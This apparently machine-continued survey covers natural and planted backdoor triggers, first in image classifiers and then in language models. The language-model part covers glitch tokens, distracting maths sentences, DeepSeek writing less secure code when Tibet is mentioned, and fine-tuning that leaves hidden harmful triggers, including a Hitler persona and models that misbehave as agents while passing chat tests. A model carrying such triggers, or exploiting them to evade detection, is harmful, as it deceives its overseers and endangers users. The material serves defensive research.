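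Both mistakes follow from the method's assumption. If interference between features causes some natural triggers, those triggers need not contain anything from the target class. The patch that Tao and colleagues found for a clean ResNet-50 looked like random pixels, and Ex-Ray might well have classified it as planted. The red polygon is a different problem, because an attacker could choose such a trigger on purpose. The hats that Khaddaj and colleagues used as a trigger on cats, which could occur in unpoisoned data, are an extreme case of the same strategy.

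Liu and colleagues tried an attack of this sort by training a poisoned CIFAR-10 model so that photographs with the trigger produced internal features similar to those of the target class. As they trained harder for this similarity, they could still detect the poisoned model, but only by wrongly flagging more clean models, from none at first to 65 percent. The poisoned model's clean accuracy also fell from 89 to 82 percent, which might reveal the attack. At a more moderate setting, accuracy fell by only one or two points and 20 percent of clean models were flagged.

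### Clean models that most detectors misjudged

Ex-Ray's results come from one team, but TrojAI's records show which clean models many detectors misjudged. Reese and colleagues took each team's best submission and identified the clean models that at least half of the teams had wrongly called poisoned. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these made up between 4 and 14 percent of the clean models, for a total of 121 out of 1,490. The other three rounds had only one or two each.

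Round 2 is one of those three, with two such models out of 72, although ABS alone had flagged at least 39 percent of the clean models in that round's training set. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a clean model that misleads one untuned detector may not mislead half of the teams' best entries, some of which had learned from labelled examples to recognise false alarms.

The evaluators looked for settings that the misjudged models had in common. For each setting, such as the architecture or the number of classes, they compared the misjudged models with 10,000 random groups of the same number of clean models. In Round 4, only the strength of adversarial training stood out, and it tended to be higher in the misjudged models. This result alone is weak evidence, since Round 4 had only six misjudged models and about one unrelated setting in twenty would stand out by chance. But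 the same pattern appeared in Round 5, which had 36 misjudged models.

In Round 5, half of the misjudged models had been trained on grocery reviews, one of eleven datasets. The evaluators suggest that the reviews may lead models to learn natural triggers, or may just differ enough from the other datasets to confuse the detectors. They also point out that the detectors had no trouble with many models that had the same settings.

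The link with adversarial training is unexpected because, according to Liu and colleagues, the programme introduced this training in Round 3 to suppress natural triggers. ABS did produce fewer false alarms in Round 3 than in Round 2 for triggers of the same size. Adversarial training may remove some natural triggers but also change a network in other ways that cause false alarms. The evaluators did not search the misjudged models for triggers, so nobody knows how many of these errors were due to natural triggers.

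### Natural triggers and existing defences

Tao and colleagues tested whether defences designed for planted triggers also work on natural ones. They ran three trigger-inversion detectors on the models in which they had found 315 natural backdoors. Neural Cleanse found 24 of them, ABS 53 and Pixel 65, all patch-type triggers. Much of the gap arises because Tao's own search also covered warps, filters and other changes. For a buyer checking whether somebody has tampered with a model, higher counts are worse, because each natural trigger detected could lead the buyer to accuse the maker of a clean model.

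Tao and colleagues also tested defences that check inputs while the model is in use. One of these, STRIP, blends each incoming picture with many clean ones. A planted trigger usually survives the blending, so the model's prediction stays the same, whereas predictions for an ordinary picture vary. They set STRIP to reject 1 percent of clean pictures and tested it on 20 ImageNet models. It let through fewer than 20 percent of triggered pictures on only four models for patches that worked on all classes, one model for patches limited to one victim class, and none for style triggers. They explain that natural triggers use features that the model also detects in ordinary pictures, so blending mixes the trigger's features with ordinary ones.

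PatchCleanser covers parts of the picture with black masks to try to hide the trigger. It could guarantee the right answer for 0.20 percent of pictures with natural patches, and for none with the other types tested. Tao and his co-authors acknowledge that the method assumes a compact trigger, while many of their triggers spread over a large area. A mask big enough to cover them would also hide the object.

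Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs and then briefly retrains the model, hardly affected the natural triggers. This makes sense if a planted trigger relies on neurons with little other use and a natural one relies on neurons that the model needs. If pruning disabled a trigger without reducing accuracy, that would then be some evidence that somebody planted it, though Tao and colleagues did not run this test. An attacker who knew about the test could train the backdoor into useful neurons instead.

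Liu and colleagues have limited evidence of a similar difference. They retrained five clean and five poisoned CIFAR-10 models to ignore the triggers that a detector had found, and measured how large a new trigger had to be. The average size rose from 19 to 97 for planted triggers and from 25.8 to 60.2 for natural ones. The clean models also lost more accuracy, 2.8 points compared with 1.0 for the poisoned models. They infer that planted backdoors are easier to repair, because a natural trigger may reflect a real similarity between two classes.

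Hardening worked better than the other defences in Tao's tests. It retrains a model on triggers that an optimizer generates during training, labelled with the true class. The results depended on which triggers the training used:

| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | Patch | Varying patch | Half of another picture | Photo filter | Sunrise style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hardening | 93.07% | 94.99% | 75.36% | 100% | 47.56% | 89.87% |
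| Hardened with patches | 91.04% | 26.93% | 11.48% | 100% | 35.93% | 73.28% |
| Hardened with style changes | 92.02% | 82.12% | 52.86% | 100% | 0% | 35.83% |

The last five columns give attack success rates. Hardening a model against patches or style changes protected it mainly against the same kind of trigger, so a developer would have to harden it against several kinds. Neither kind of hardening helped against pasting in half of another picture. Hardening has the practical advantage that the developer doesn't need to know whether anyone planted the trigger.

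### False alarms in recent detectors

Some recent detectors reportedly raise few false alarms. Popovic and colleagues assume that the defender can only send a model pictures and read its answers. Their method changes a candidate trigger at random, mostly keeps changes that raise its success rate, and reports a backdoor if the final trigger works more than 95 percent of the time. In comparisons across four datasets, it flagged at most 4 percent of clean models and between 74 and 100 percent of poisoned ones.

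These low rates may partly reflect the limits of the search. With access to the models' internals, Tao and colleagues found patches that worked on more than 95 percent of pictures for three of their twenty clean CIFAR-10 models, and on more than 93 percent for several others. The two studies may have allowed different trigger sizes, but a more powerful search still finds more natural triggers, so it can make a detector worse at telling tampered models from clean ones.

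Popovic and colleagues had this problem with handwritten digits. The images were 28 × 28 pixels, and some of the patches planted in their test models were as large as 10 × 10. When they allowed patches of that size, they could also find triggers for clean models, with success rates approaching 100 percent. These triggers were in the middle of the image, where the digit is. When the method gave the wrong target class for a poisoned model, that class was always 8, presumably because a few strokes turn many other digits into an 8.

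Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, avoid looking for triggers. They assume that the defender trusts an earlier version of the model and wants to check an update. The defender first carries out 15 clean updates on trusted data and records how much the distribution of activity in a late layer changes for each class. If the new update changes it by much more than these did, the method reports tampering. The table shows how many of ten clean models each detector flagged on each dataset:

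| Detector | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Traffic signs | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 3 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| ABS | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| FeatuRE, which looks for triggers among internal features | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Pasini and colleagues, after one update | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pasini and colleagues, after two updates | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The false-positive rate of Neural Cleanse ranges from 10 to 70 percent, so a detector's rate means little unless the dataset is given. Finding no false alarms among 40 clean models is a good result, but it is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 percent. The method is also sensitive to its reference, since one more harmless update produced false alarms on every dataset (last row). Pasini and colleagues suggest measuring the clean updates again whenever trusted data becomes available.

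A detector can also raise false alarms that have nothing to do with natural triggers, by mistaking ordinary differences in training for tampering. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that looks for traces of a backdoor in how fine-tuning changes a model's weights. The published version had no false positives among models trained with the same settings, but it then flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the method still caught every poisoned model in that test.

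### What an alarm means when few models are poisoned

*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) reports one of the highest false-positive rates. On ten clean and ten poisoned networks, its detector had a false-positive rate of 50 percent and a true-positive rate of 94 percent. The detector looks for triggers that a person could wear. For each identity the network can output, it first optimizes an abstract pattern that makes the network output that identity, then searches a collection of sunglasses, hats, masks and similar items for the closest match. If that item changes the network's output on more than 80 percent of faces, the detector reports a backdoor.

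In this test, half of the networks were poisoned, so about 65 percent of alarms would be right. Suppose instead that a company screens 10,000 downloaded networks, of which 1 percent are poisoned. The detector catches 94 of the 100 poisoned networks and also flags 4,950 of the 9,900 clean ones. The chance that an alarm is right is

94 / (94 + 4,950) ≈ 1.9 percent.

The absence of an alarm is more informative, because only 6 of the 4,956 networks that pass are poisoned, or about 0.1 percent, compared with 1 percent before the test. The detector could therefore help a company that is willing to discard half of the candidate networks, but an alarm would be useless as evidence against a supplier.

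Ex-Ray misses some poisoned models in exchange for a larger share of correct alarms. By the same calculation, if 1 percent of models were poisoned, about 17 percent of its alarms would be correct at its Round 2 polygon rates, compared with 2 percent for ABS alone. For half of the alarms from Raj's detector to be correct, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.95 percent.

These numbers are illustrations, because nobody knows what share of published models are poisoned, and ten clean networks are too few for a precise estimate. If five of the ten are false positives, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent. The 94 percent figure can't be a count out of ten, so it presumably comes from averaging or interpolation.

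### Tampering and exploitability

Raj and colleagues count the flagged clean networks as false positives, but also take them as evidence that the detector finds "inadvertent backdoors". Their procedure gives some support to this reading, because a clean network could be flagged only if pasting an ordinary accessory onto the face changed the network's answer to one particular identity on more than 80 percent of test images. Such an accessory could help an impostor whether or not anyone had planted the backdoor.

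A detector may be trying to find out whether somebody tampered with a model, or whether somebody could exploit it. Tampering is a matter of history, and exploitability is a matter of behaviour. The cases described so far give different combinations of answers:

| Case | Did somebody tamper with the model? | Could somebody exploit it? |
|---|---|---|
| A clean VGG16 with a small patch that works on 94 percent of photographs | No | Yes |
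| A clean digit classifier with a patch that draws an 8 over the digit | No | Hardly, since a person would also see an 8 |
| A clean model flagged because of its learning rate | No | The alarm gives no evidence either way |
| A model with a planted polygon | Yes | Yes, by anyone who learns the trigger |
| A model with a trigger locked by a digital signature | Yes | Only by someone with a valid signature |
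| A model whose owner planted a trigger as a watermark | Yes, but for a legitimate purpose | Possibly, if the trigger leaks |

Watermarks are triggers that owners put into their own models to recognize copies. Popovic and colleagues note that their detector would also find watermarks, and they leave the defender to decide whether those matter. They also treat any trigger with a high success rate as a vulnerability, "whether a deliberate or accidental" one.

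A detector that wrongly reports tampering may still have found an exploitable weakness, but only if it produces a trigger that passes further tests. The trigger should work on images not used in the search, do much better than a control patch, and not change how people label the images. For an attack on a camera, it should also work when printed and viewed from different angles and distances. An alarm based only on weights or internal activity doesn't provide a trigger to test.

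Whether a trigger was planted also affects what a developer should do. If it was, removing it isn't enough, because the attacker may have planted others and may still have access to the data or the training code. Liu and colleagues recommend not using such models at all. If the trigger is natural, they suggest using the model with care, improving the data, or publishing a measure of how similar its classes are, so that users know where to expect mistakes. They write that a model's makers shouldn't be blamed for natural backdoors because these are inevitable. That is reasonable when the classes are two nearly identical birds, but less so when the trigger is a patch that hardening would have removed with a two-point drop in accuracy.

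Methods that compare a model with a trusted version can detect tampering well, but they are poorly suited to measuring how exploitable the model is. If the trusted version in Pasini and colleagues' method already has a natural trigger, and a clean update leaves that trigger in place, the method should not flag it. Repeating the training has the same limitation. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) proposes checking an outside trainer's work by repeating the training elsewhere, which requires no assumptions about what a trigger looks like. A natural trigger would probably appear in every copy, so comparing the copies would not reveal it.

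### A benchmark for both

Most benchmarks label each model clean or poisoned and count every alarm on a clean model as a mistake. This measures how well a detector finds tampering, but it penalizes the detector for finding a natural trigger that an attacker could use. If benchmarks instead counted every working trigger as a success, a detector could score well by finding one in every model without identifying which ones were poisoned.

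A better benchmark would require two separate answers about each model: the probability that somebody tampered with it, and a list of triggers with their victim and target classes. The organizers would compare the probability with their records of how they made the model. They would test the triggers on new pictures and report the success rate at several fixed sizes, along with the success rate of control patches.

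Planted triggers are usually stronger than natural ones, so the benchmark would need models that break this pattern. Some poisoned models should have weak triggers, or triggers that resemble the target class, like the red polygon. Some clean models should have strong natural triggers, which Reese and colleagues suggest producing by exaggerating a misleading correlation in the training data, such as the one between soccer fields and schools. They propose scoring each model's natural vulnerability and testing whether detectors raise more false alarms on models with higher scores. This test would answer the question that Round 11 left open. However, their score counts any increase in errors, so the benchmark should also measure how often a trigger produces one particular label.

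Each poisoned model should be compared with a clean model that has the same architecture, settings and training photographs, but without the attacker's changes. If a patch works on 90 percent of photographs for the poisoned model and 85 percent for the clean one, the attacker added little. If it works on only 5 percent for the clean model, planting probably explains nearly all of its effect. Training several clean models from different random starting weights would show how much the difference varies by chance.

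The benchmark would need many more clean models than recent papers have used. To show with 95 percent confidence that a detector's false-positive rate is below 1 percent, the organizers would have to test it on about 300 clean models and get no false alarms. These models should come from a range of datasets and training settings, including different learning rates and adversarial training. The organizers should also state what fraction of alarms would be correct if 1 percent or 0.1 percent of models were poisoned.

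The exploitability score would still be a lower limit, because a failed search doesn't prove that no trigger exists, and the cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues would escape any efficient search. The organizers should therefore fix the number of pictures and the computing time each detector may use, and repeat the measurement when better search methods appear. A model's exploitability score could then rise from one year to the next even if the model and its record of tampering stayed the same.

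## Do language models have triggers that nobody planted?

An image classifier assigns labels from a fixed list, so researchers can test a trigger by counting how often it produces the target label. A language model writes free text, and many answers to the same request can be acceptable, so researchers have to pick a behaviour, such as a wrong answer to a maths problem, insecure code or one particular sentence, and find a way to recognize it. As with cues in photographs, they also need a control, which here is another text of about the same length. A language model's output is usually partly random, so it may solve a problem once and fail the next time. Researchers have to repeat each request many times to separate the errors that a trigger adds from those that would have happened anyway.

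Early work avoided the difficulty by using tasks with fixed answers. (The "tomatoes" trigger of Tao and colleagues also involved such a task, since the model only had to label a review positive or negative.) *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) describes short word sequences that steer reading-comprehension models towards a chosen answer. The sequences worked on nearly half of the "who", "when" and "where" questions for one model, and to some degree on models with other designs.

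*Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) reports triggers such as "Email Cancel Send" in RoBERTa, a language model, and attributes them to unclean training data. These words look like button labels left over from web pages, but such leftovers can't be the whole explanation, because three-word triggers from RoBERTa also worked on BERT, which was trained on books and Wikipedia. Their average success rates on BERT were 19 to 46 percent across six tasks, compared with 4 to 21 percent for random words.

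The chapter on natural trojans in large language models in TrojAI's final report calls the literature on them scarce. The chapter's experiments do not add to that literature, because they examine how models with planted triggers distribute their attention over the words of a prompt. Most evidence on natural triggers comes from research that uses other names for them.

### Tokens that a model has hardly seen

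Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build this vocabulary from a smaller collection of text than they use to train the model, so it can contain tokens that almost never appear in the training text. These "glitch tokens", of which "SolidGoldMagikarp" is the best known, can make a model produce invented or garbled text.

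Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched for such tokens in 24 open models. A model stores a vector for each token, and training pushes the output vectors of tokens that never occur in a common direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the vectors of some tokens that they knew to be unused, which gave a reference vector u, and computed

1 − (Eᵢ · u) / (‖Eᵢ‖ ‖u‖)

for each token i with vector Eᵢ. The result is close to 0 if the token's vector points the same way as those of unused tokens. Many models have separate vectors for reading and writing tokens. For these models, Land and Bartolo used the length of the reading vector instead, since training tends to leave it near zero for unused tokens. They then asked each model to repeat the most suspicious 2 percent of its tokens, and confirmed a token if the model never gave it a probability of 1 percent or more. To check this shortcut,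 they tested nearly the whole vocabulary of one model, OLMo. The suspicious 2 percent contained 175 of the 191 tokens that it could not repeat.

Every model had some confirmed tokens, typically 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary. The number depended heavily on whether the tokenizer and the model were trained on the same data. GPT-NeoX, which was trained on the same collection of text as its tokenizer, had 10. GPT-J, which has a vocabulary of about the same size but uses the tokenizer from the older GPT-2, had 200. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, although the two share a tokenizer. Land and Bartolo could search the data used to train StarCoder2's tokenizer, and they traced several useless tokens to a single file of solutions to a word game in Swiss German dialects.

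Glitch tokens are the most trigger-like of the natural cases in one respect, because each is a fixed, rare string that an ordinary test would miss. Unlike a planted trigger, which training ties to a response, a glitch token causes trouble because training hardly tied it to anything, so it seldom has anything like a target class. One exception may be a token that appeared to make GPT-4o end its answer. An attacker could put such a token on a web page to interrupt an AI agent that reads it. The test that confirmed glitch tokens checked only whether a model could repeat each one, not how it affected the rest of an answer, so the number of confirmed tokens doesn't show how many would work as triggers.

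### Irrelevant sentences after a maths problem

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that make models fail at maths without changing the problem. They had GPT-4o add text to 1,618 problems that DeepSeek V3 could solve, and revise it up to 20 times until V3 gave a wrong answer. This worked for 574 problems. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that reasons step by step before it answers, also got 114 of these wrong. Human reviewers found that only 60 percent of the alterations kept the original meaning.

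From the successful cases the researchers took three sentences that could follow any problem:

1. "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments."
2. "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."
3. "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

They added each of the three sentences to 225 other problems and compared the error rates with those for the unaltered problems. R1's error rates were 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0 times as high, and those of a smaller model trained on R1's answers were 1.94, 1.24 and 1.24 times as high. The headline result is a combined error rate, which counts a problem if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. It was 4.5 percent for R1, three times the normal rate of 1.5 percent, and 8.0 percent for the smaller model, 2.83 times its normal rate.

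Most of this increase could come from counting three attempts against one. If a model fails 1.5 percent of the time and its failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in three attempts is

1 − 0.985³ ≈ 4.4 percent,

with no trigger at all. The same calculation gives 8.2 percent for the smaller model. A model's failures are not really independent, because some problems are harder than others, so the sentences may still have had an effect. The factors for single sentences are the fairer measure, and on 225 problems an error rate of 1.5 percent amounts to only three or four failures.

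The sentence about cats seems to have had the least effect. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* states in its summary that this sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but if the results follow the order of the list, it made no difference to R1. The question about 175 had the most effect on R1, and a person might also take it as a hint. The sentence about savings contains a percentage that could end up in a calculation about money.

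The sentences may have a larger effect on the length of answers. With a sentence added, 28 percent of R1's answers were more than 1.5 times as long as the original, and 4.8 percent were more than four times as long. Longer answers cost more to produce, so lengthening them could be an attack in itself. But two answers to the same unaltered problem also differ in length, and a fair test would subtract that difference.

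### Sentence patterns and formats

Grammar can serve as a cue as well. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, study "templates", which are recurring sequences of parts of speech, such as an adverb followed by a verb and a name. A template τ is a potential shortcut for a subject area d if

P(τ | d) is much larger than P(τ),

so that the pattern is far more common in that area than in the training data as a whole. In their opening example, a model correctly answers "France" when someone asks where Paris is located, and gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but no meaning.

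To test whether training can create such a link, they wrote 21,606 examples from facts in Wikipedia and gave each kind of fact, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work, its own template. They then fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes, training the finished models further on these examples. The largest model completed 94 percent of the facts correctly in their own template and 40 percent in a template from another kind of fact. Replacing important words with their opposites hardly changed its accuracy as long as the template stayed the same, but filling the grammatical slots with random words of the right type reduced it to 13 percent. Grammar alone was therefore not enough, and the nonsense question about Paris is not typical of these models.

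Shaib and colleagues created this correlation on purpose, so the experiment shows that models can learn it, not that ordinary data contain it. To look for it in ordinary data, they used tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions generated from fixed templates. On one task, classifying the sentiment of short messages, OLMo-2's accuracy fell from 85 percent with reworded familiar templates to 48 percent with other reworded templates. GPT-4o's fell from 69 to 36 percent, but Shaib and colleagues call this result speculative because they could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on FlanV2. The sentence pattern also affected how often some models refused requests.

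The method exaggerates these gaps. It counts a template as familiar for a given example if the model answers correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if not. A close rewording of a template that has just failed will often fail too, whatever the cause, so some of the gap would appear even in a model that had learned no link between grammar and subject.

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from ordinary training data. Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant by training it on a mixture of datasets, each with its own purpose and style. Murray and colleagues studied Tülu 3, an assistant whose developers have published all of this data. The word "elucidate" appears in the data about 2,000 times, and 85 percent of those uses are in a single collection of programming exercises. Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded questions about language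 with computer code.

Mathematical notation has a similar effect. In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, 23 percent of the problems contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07 percent in the other maths datasets. In the same dataset, 65 percent of the answers use a software tool for algebra. When people use Tülu 3, it has no access to this tool, so it makes up the results. Adding LaTeX to ordinary problems without changing their content made the model try to use the tool 50 percent more often and get fewer answers right.

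In another test, the researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which call for one-word answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70 percent shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14 percent, while Qwen2, a model from another developer, hardly changed. If the new style had made the questions harder, Qwen2 should have done worse too. The style is a natural trigger in the sense that one simple change, which a user could make without noticing, affects many different questions. It is a weak trigger, though, because Tülu 3 still correctly answered most of the questions it would otherwise have got right.

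Murray and colleagues also built an automatic search for such failures in commercial models. The search keeps the prompts that produce the worst answers and combines their features into new prompts. In one failure, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5 + 8 = 13 and replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. The researchers reworded the 45 best prompts from each search in 20 ways and collected 100 answers to each version. In most searches the average failure rate was in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly. The failures are reproducible, but these rates don't show how often users would encounter them, because the search selected prompts that made the models fail.

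### Less secure code for Tibet

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a natural, or possibly planted, cue with more serious consequences. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1 and added phrases about who the code was for to the model's standing instructions. It ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of phrases, and another language model rated the security of the code. Without any such phrase, 19 percent of R1's programs had serious vulnerabilities. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share was 27.2 percent. References to the Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

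The rise for Tibet is 8.2 percentage points, or 43 percent of the original 19 percent rate, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50 percent. If the 19 percent comes from the single combination without any phrases, each rate is based on 250 programs, and the difference is about 2.2 standard errors. Among 120 comparisons, chance alone would produce one or two increases that large on average. The result is stronger than this suggests because the tasks were the same each time, which removes some of the random variation, and because several of the significant increases involved topics that the Chinese government treats as sensitive.

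The rating model is another possible source of error. It agreed with a human expert on whether code was vulnerable in 91 percent of 85 cases. Random mistakes would tend to hide a real difference, but the rating model could also create a false one if it rated code as more vulnerable when a comment or variable name mentioned Tibet. CrowdStrike does not report removing such mentions before the rating. Rating the code again without them would easily settle this.

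If the effect is real, it could have several origins. DeepSeek could have trained R1 to write bad code for certain groups, but CrowdStrike considers this unlikely. CrowdStrike thinks the effect is more likely a side effect of training R1 to follow Chinese rules, which require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". This training may have taught R1 to associate certain names with something bad, which then affected its code. The association could also have come earlier, from the text on which DeepSeek first trained the model.

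CrowdStrike found the same pattern, often stronger, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. This suggests that the pattern can spread through R1's answers, unless Llama already had it. The finding doesn't show how R1 acquired the pattern.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In some refusals, R1's reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, but its final answer was a one-sentence apology. Refusal is a much stronger response than the change in code quality, and it may well be deliberate. If DeepSeek trained R1 to refuse such requests, the response was planted, though by the developer rather than an intruder. The same name could therefore trigger a deliberate refusal and an accidental change in code quality in the same model.

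CrowdStrike has an interest in the result, because it sells protection against insecure software and advertises its products at the end of the article. This doesn't justify dismissing the finding, but it is a reason to want a replication. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) lists the case in a database of AI incidents, but the entry relies on CrowdStrike's own experiment, so it isn't a replication.

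### Triggers that appear as a side effect of fine-tuning

CrowdStrike compares its finding to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Developers have tried to prevent this by adding harmless training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that the bad behaviour then often seems to disappear but returns when a prompt resembles the harmful part of the training data.

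In each of their experiments, the model generalized well beyond what the researchers had put into the data:

| What the researchers planted | What the model generalized | Harmful answers in that context | Harmful answers otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous ingredients in fish recipes, mixed with four times as many harmless recipes without fish (GPT-4o) | Harmful answers to questions about other subjects that mention the sea or fishing | 1.4 to 8.7% on three questions | 0% |
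| Insecure code, mixed with four times as many ordinary helpful answers (GPT-4o) | Harmful answers on many subjects when the instructions ask for a piece of Python code | 22.3% | Below 0.4% |
| Insecure code that the user had asked for as teaching material (GPT-4.1) | Harmful answers on many subjects when the user mentions preparing a class | 7.1% | Nearly 0% |

The fish recipes show most clearly how a backdoor's trigger and behavior can both become broader than what was planted. The researchers linked fish to poison only in recipes, but the model also gave harmful answers to someone who was bored on a fishing trip or wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. It gave these answers at far lower rates than most planted triggers produce, but a tester who did not know about the recipes would have difficulty finding them.

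Further training on harmless data weakened such a trigger but did not fully remove it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful answers. When prompts included a request for Python code, 0.41 percent of the model's answers were still harmful (about ten in 2,400), ten times the rate without the request.

Sometimes the trigger is text that researchers wrote to prevent the problem. In "inoculation prompting", developers add an instruction during fine-tuning that makes the bad behaviour look like something the user requested, and leave the instruction out when people use the model. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on a dataset from Betley and colleagues' *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). They describe the dataset as containing 90 questions with answers that match Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner,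 and 3,000 unrelated harmless examples. The 90 questions all ask for the answer in an unusual format. GPT-4.1 learned to adopt Hitler's persona and give harmful answers on other subjects when asked for this format, and to behave normally otherwise. Betley and colleagues had planted the format and the biographical details, but not the identity or the harmful views.

Dubiński and colleagues then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When they asked for a name in the unusual format but left out this instruction, most of the new models never or almost never answered "Hitler". Without inoculation, 31 percent of answers had been "Hitler". When they included the instruction, nearly all answers were. Some models also answered "Hitler" after the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, or after an unrelated one that shared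 a few words with the original. The results varied greatly between training runs. After one harmless instruction about being funny, some models never answered "Hitler", while others did so 90 percent of the time.

Two changes to the training weakened such triggers. One was to train the model on answers that it had written itself. In a separate experiment with wrong answers to trivia questions, this lowered GPT-4.1's rate of harmful answers from 21.6 to 11.6 percent after the exact training instruction, and to zero after the opposite instruction. The other change was to include step-by-step reasoning in the training data.

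Dubiński and colleagues compare conditional misalignment to a backdoor that a model learns incidentally. The models did generalize incidentally, but the researchers chose the harmful examples and gave them a distinctive style or subject, so the experiments simulate an accidental backdoor. Researchers who built sleeper-agent models trained in a complete trigger and response, whereas Dubiński and colleagues left the model to work out part of both. They also cite a less artificial case from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who gave safety training to models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Nobody had planted a trigger, but after the training the models behaved well in chat-like tests, while up to 70 percent of the earlier misbehaviour remained when they worked as agents.

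Fine-tuning can go wrong even without harmful examples. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own setting. After fine-tuning, the rate of inappropriate answers in other settings rose from 0.6–3.4 percent to 29.2–51.1 percent on questions of gender equality, and from at most 2.4 percent to 11.9–31.2 percent on privacy. This resembles a trigger only in part, because the models had learned a behaviour that suits one setting and applied it in others. They did not respond to a difference in context, whereas a model with a backdoor responds too strongly to one.

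### Accidental triggers for planted behaviour

Competitions to find planted triggers have turned up many that nobody planted. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition. The organizers fine-tuned the language model Pythia so that 1,000 trigger texts each produced one of 100 target texts. Contestants received all the targets, along with the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

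The organizers scored each entry in two ways. One score measured how closely the model's output matched the target when it received the contestant's text. The other, called recall, measured how closely the contestant's texts resembled the planted triggers. For target i it was

Recallᵢ = (1/|Yᵢ|) Σ max BLEU(x, y),

where the sum runs over the planted triggers y in Yᵢ, the maximum is over the contestant's texts x, and BLEU is a standard measure of how many word sequences two texts share. The winners scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the targets but only 0.167 for recall. Submitting random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have earned a recall of 0.14 to 0.17. The winners could thus make the model produce nearly every planted output, but with texts that resembled the planted triggers no more than random guesses did. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language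 Models* (2026) draws on the same results to question whether such searches are suitable for auditing models.

The planted triggers did not stand out from similar texts. When contestants started a search at a planted trigger, they could often find a better one nearby. The organizers tried to correct this for the final round and partly succeeded.

Maloyan and colleagues suggest that language models may have weaknesses that attackers can exploit without planting anything. The competition is weak evidence for that, because all the models were poisoned. One team found that a search for a trigger for one target went faster if it started from the planted trigger for another, even when the texts had nothing in common. The poisoning may therefore have made all the planted outputs easier to reach, in which case the accidental triggers would be by-products of it. Running the same searches on the original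 Pythia would show how many succeed without the poisoning. Each trigger was also a complete prompt for one output, which makes the triggers closer to adversarial examples for a single image than to a sticker that works on most photographs.

A competition in 2024 asked for universal triggers. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, had poisoned five copies of Llama-2 so that a secret string at the end of any question made the model give harmful answers. A separate model scored the answers, with lower scores for more harmful ones:

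| Model | No trigger | Planted trigger | Best string from any team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | −7.5 | −7.3 |

For model 4, one team found the planted trigger exactly, and another found a stronger string that shared no tokens with it. This was the only submission that beat a planted trigger. Rando and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are a strong upper bound on how badly a string can make a model behave. But the organizers had poisoned 25 percent of the training data to make the triggers strong, so a weaker attack might be easier to beat. Even random strings lowered every model's average score, with model 1's falling from 2.8 to −0.5, though again there was no clean model for comparison.

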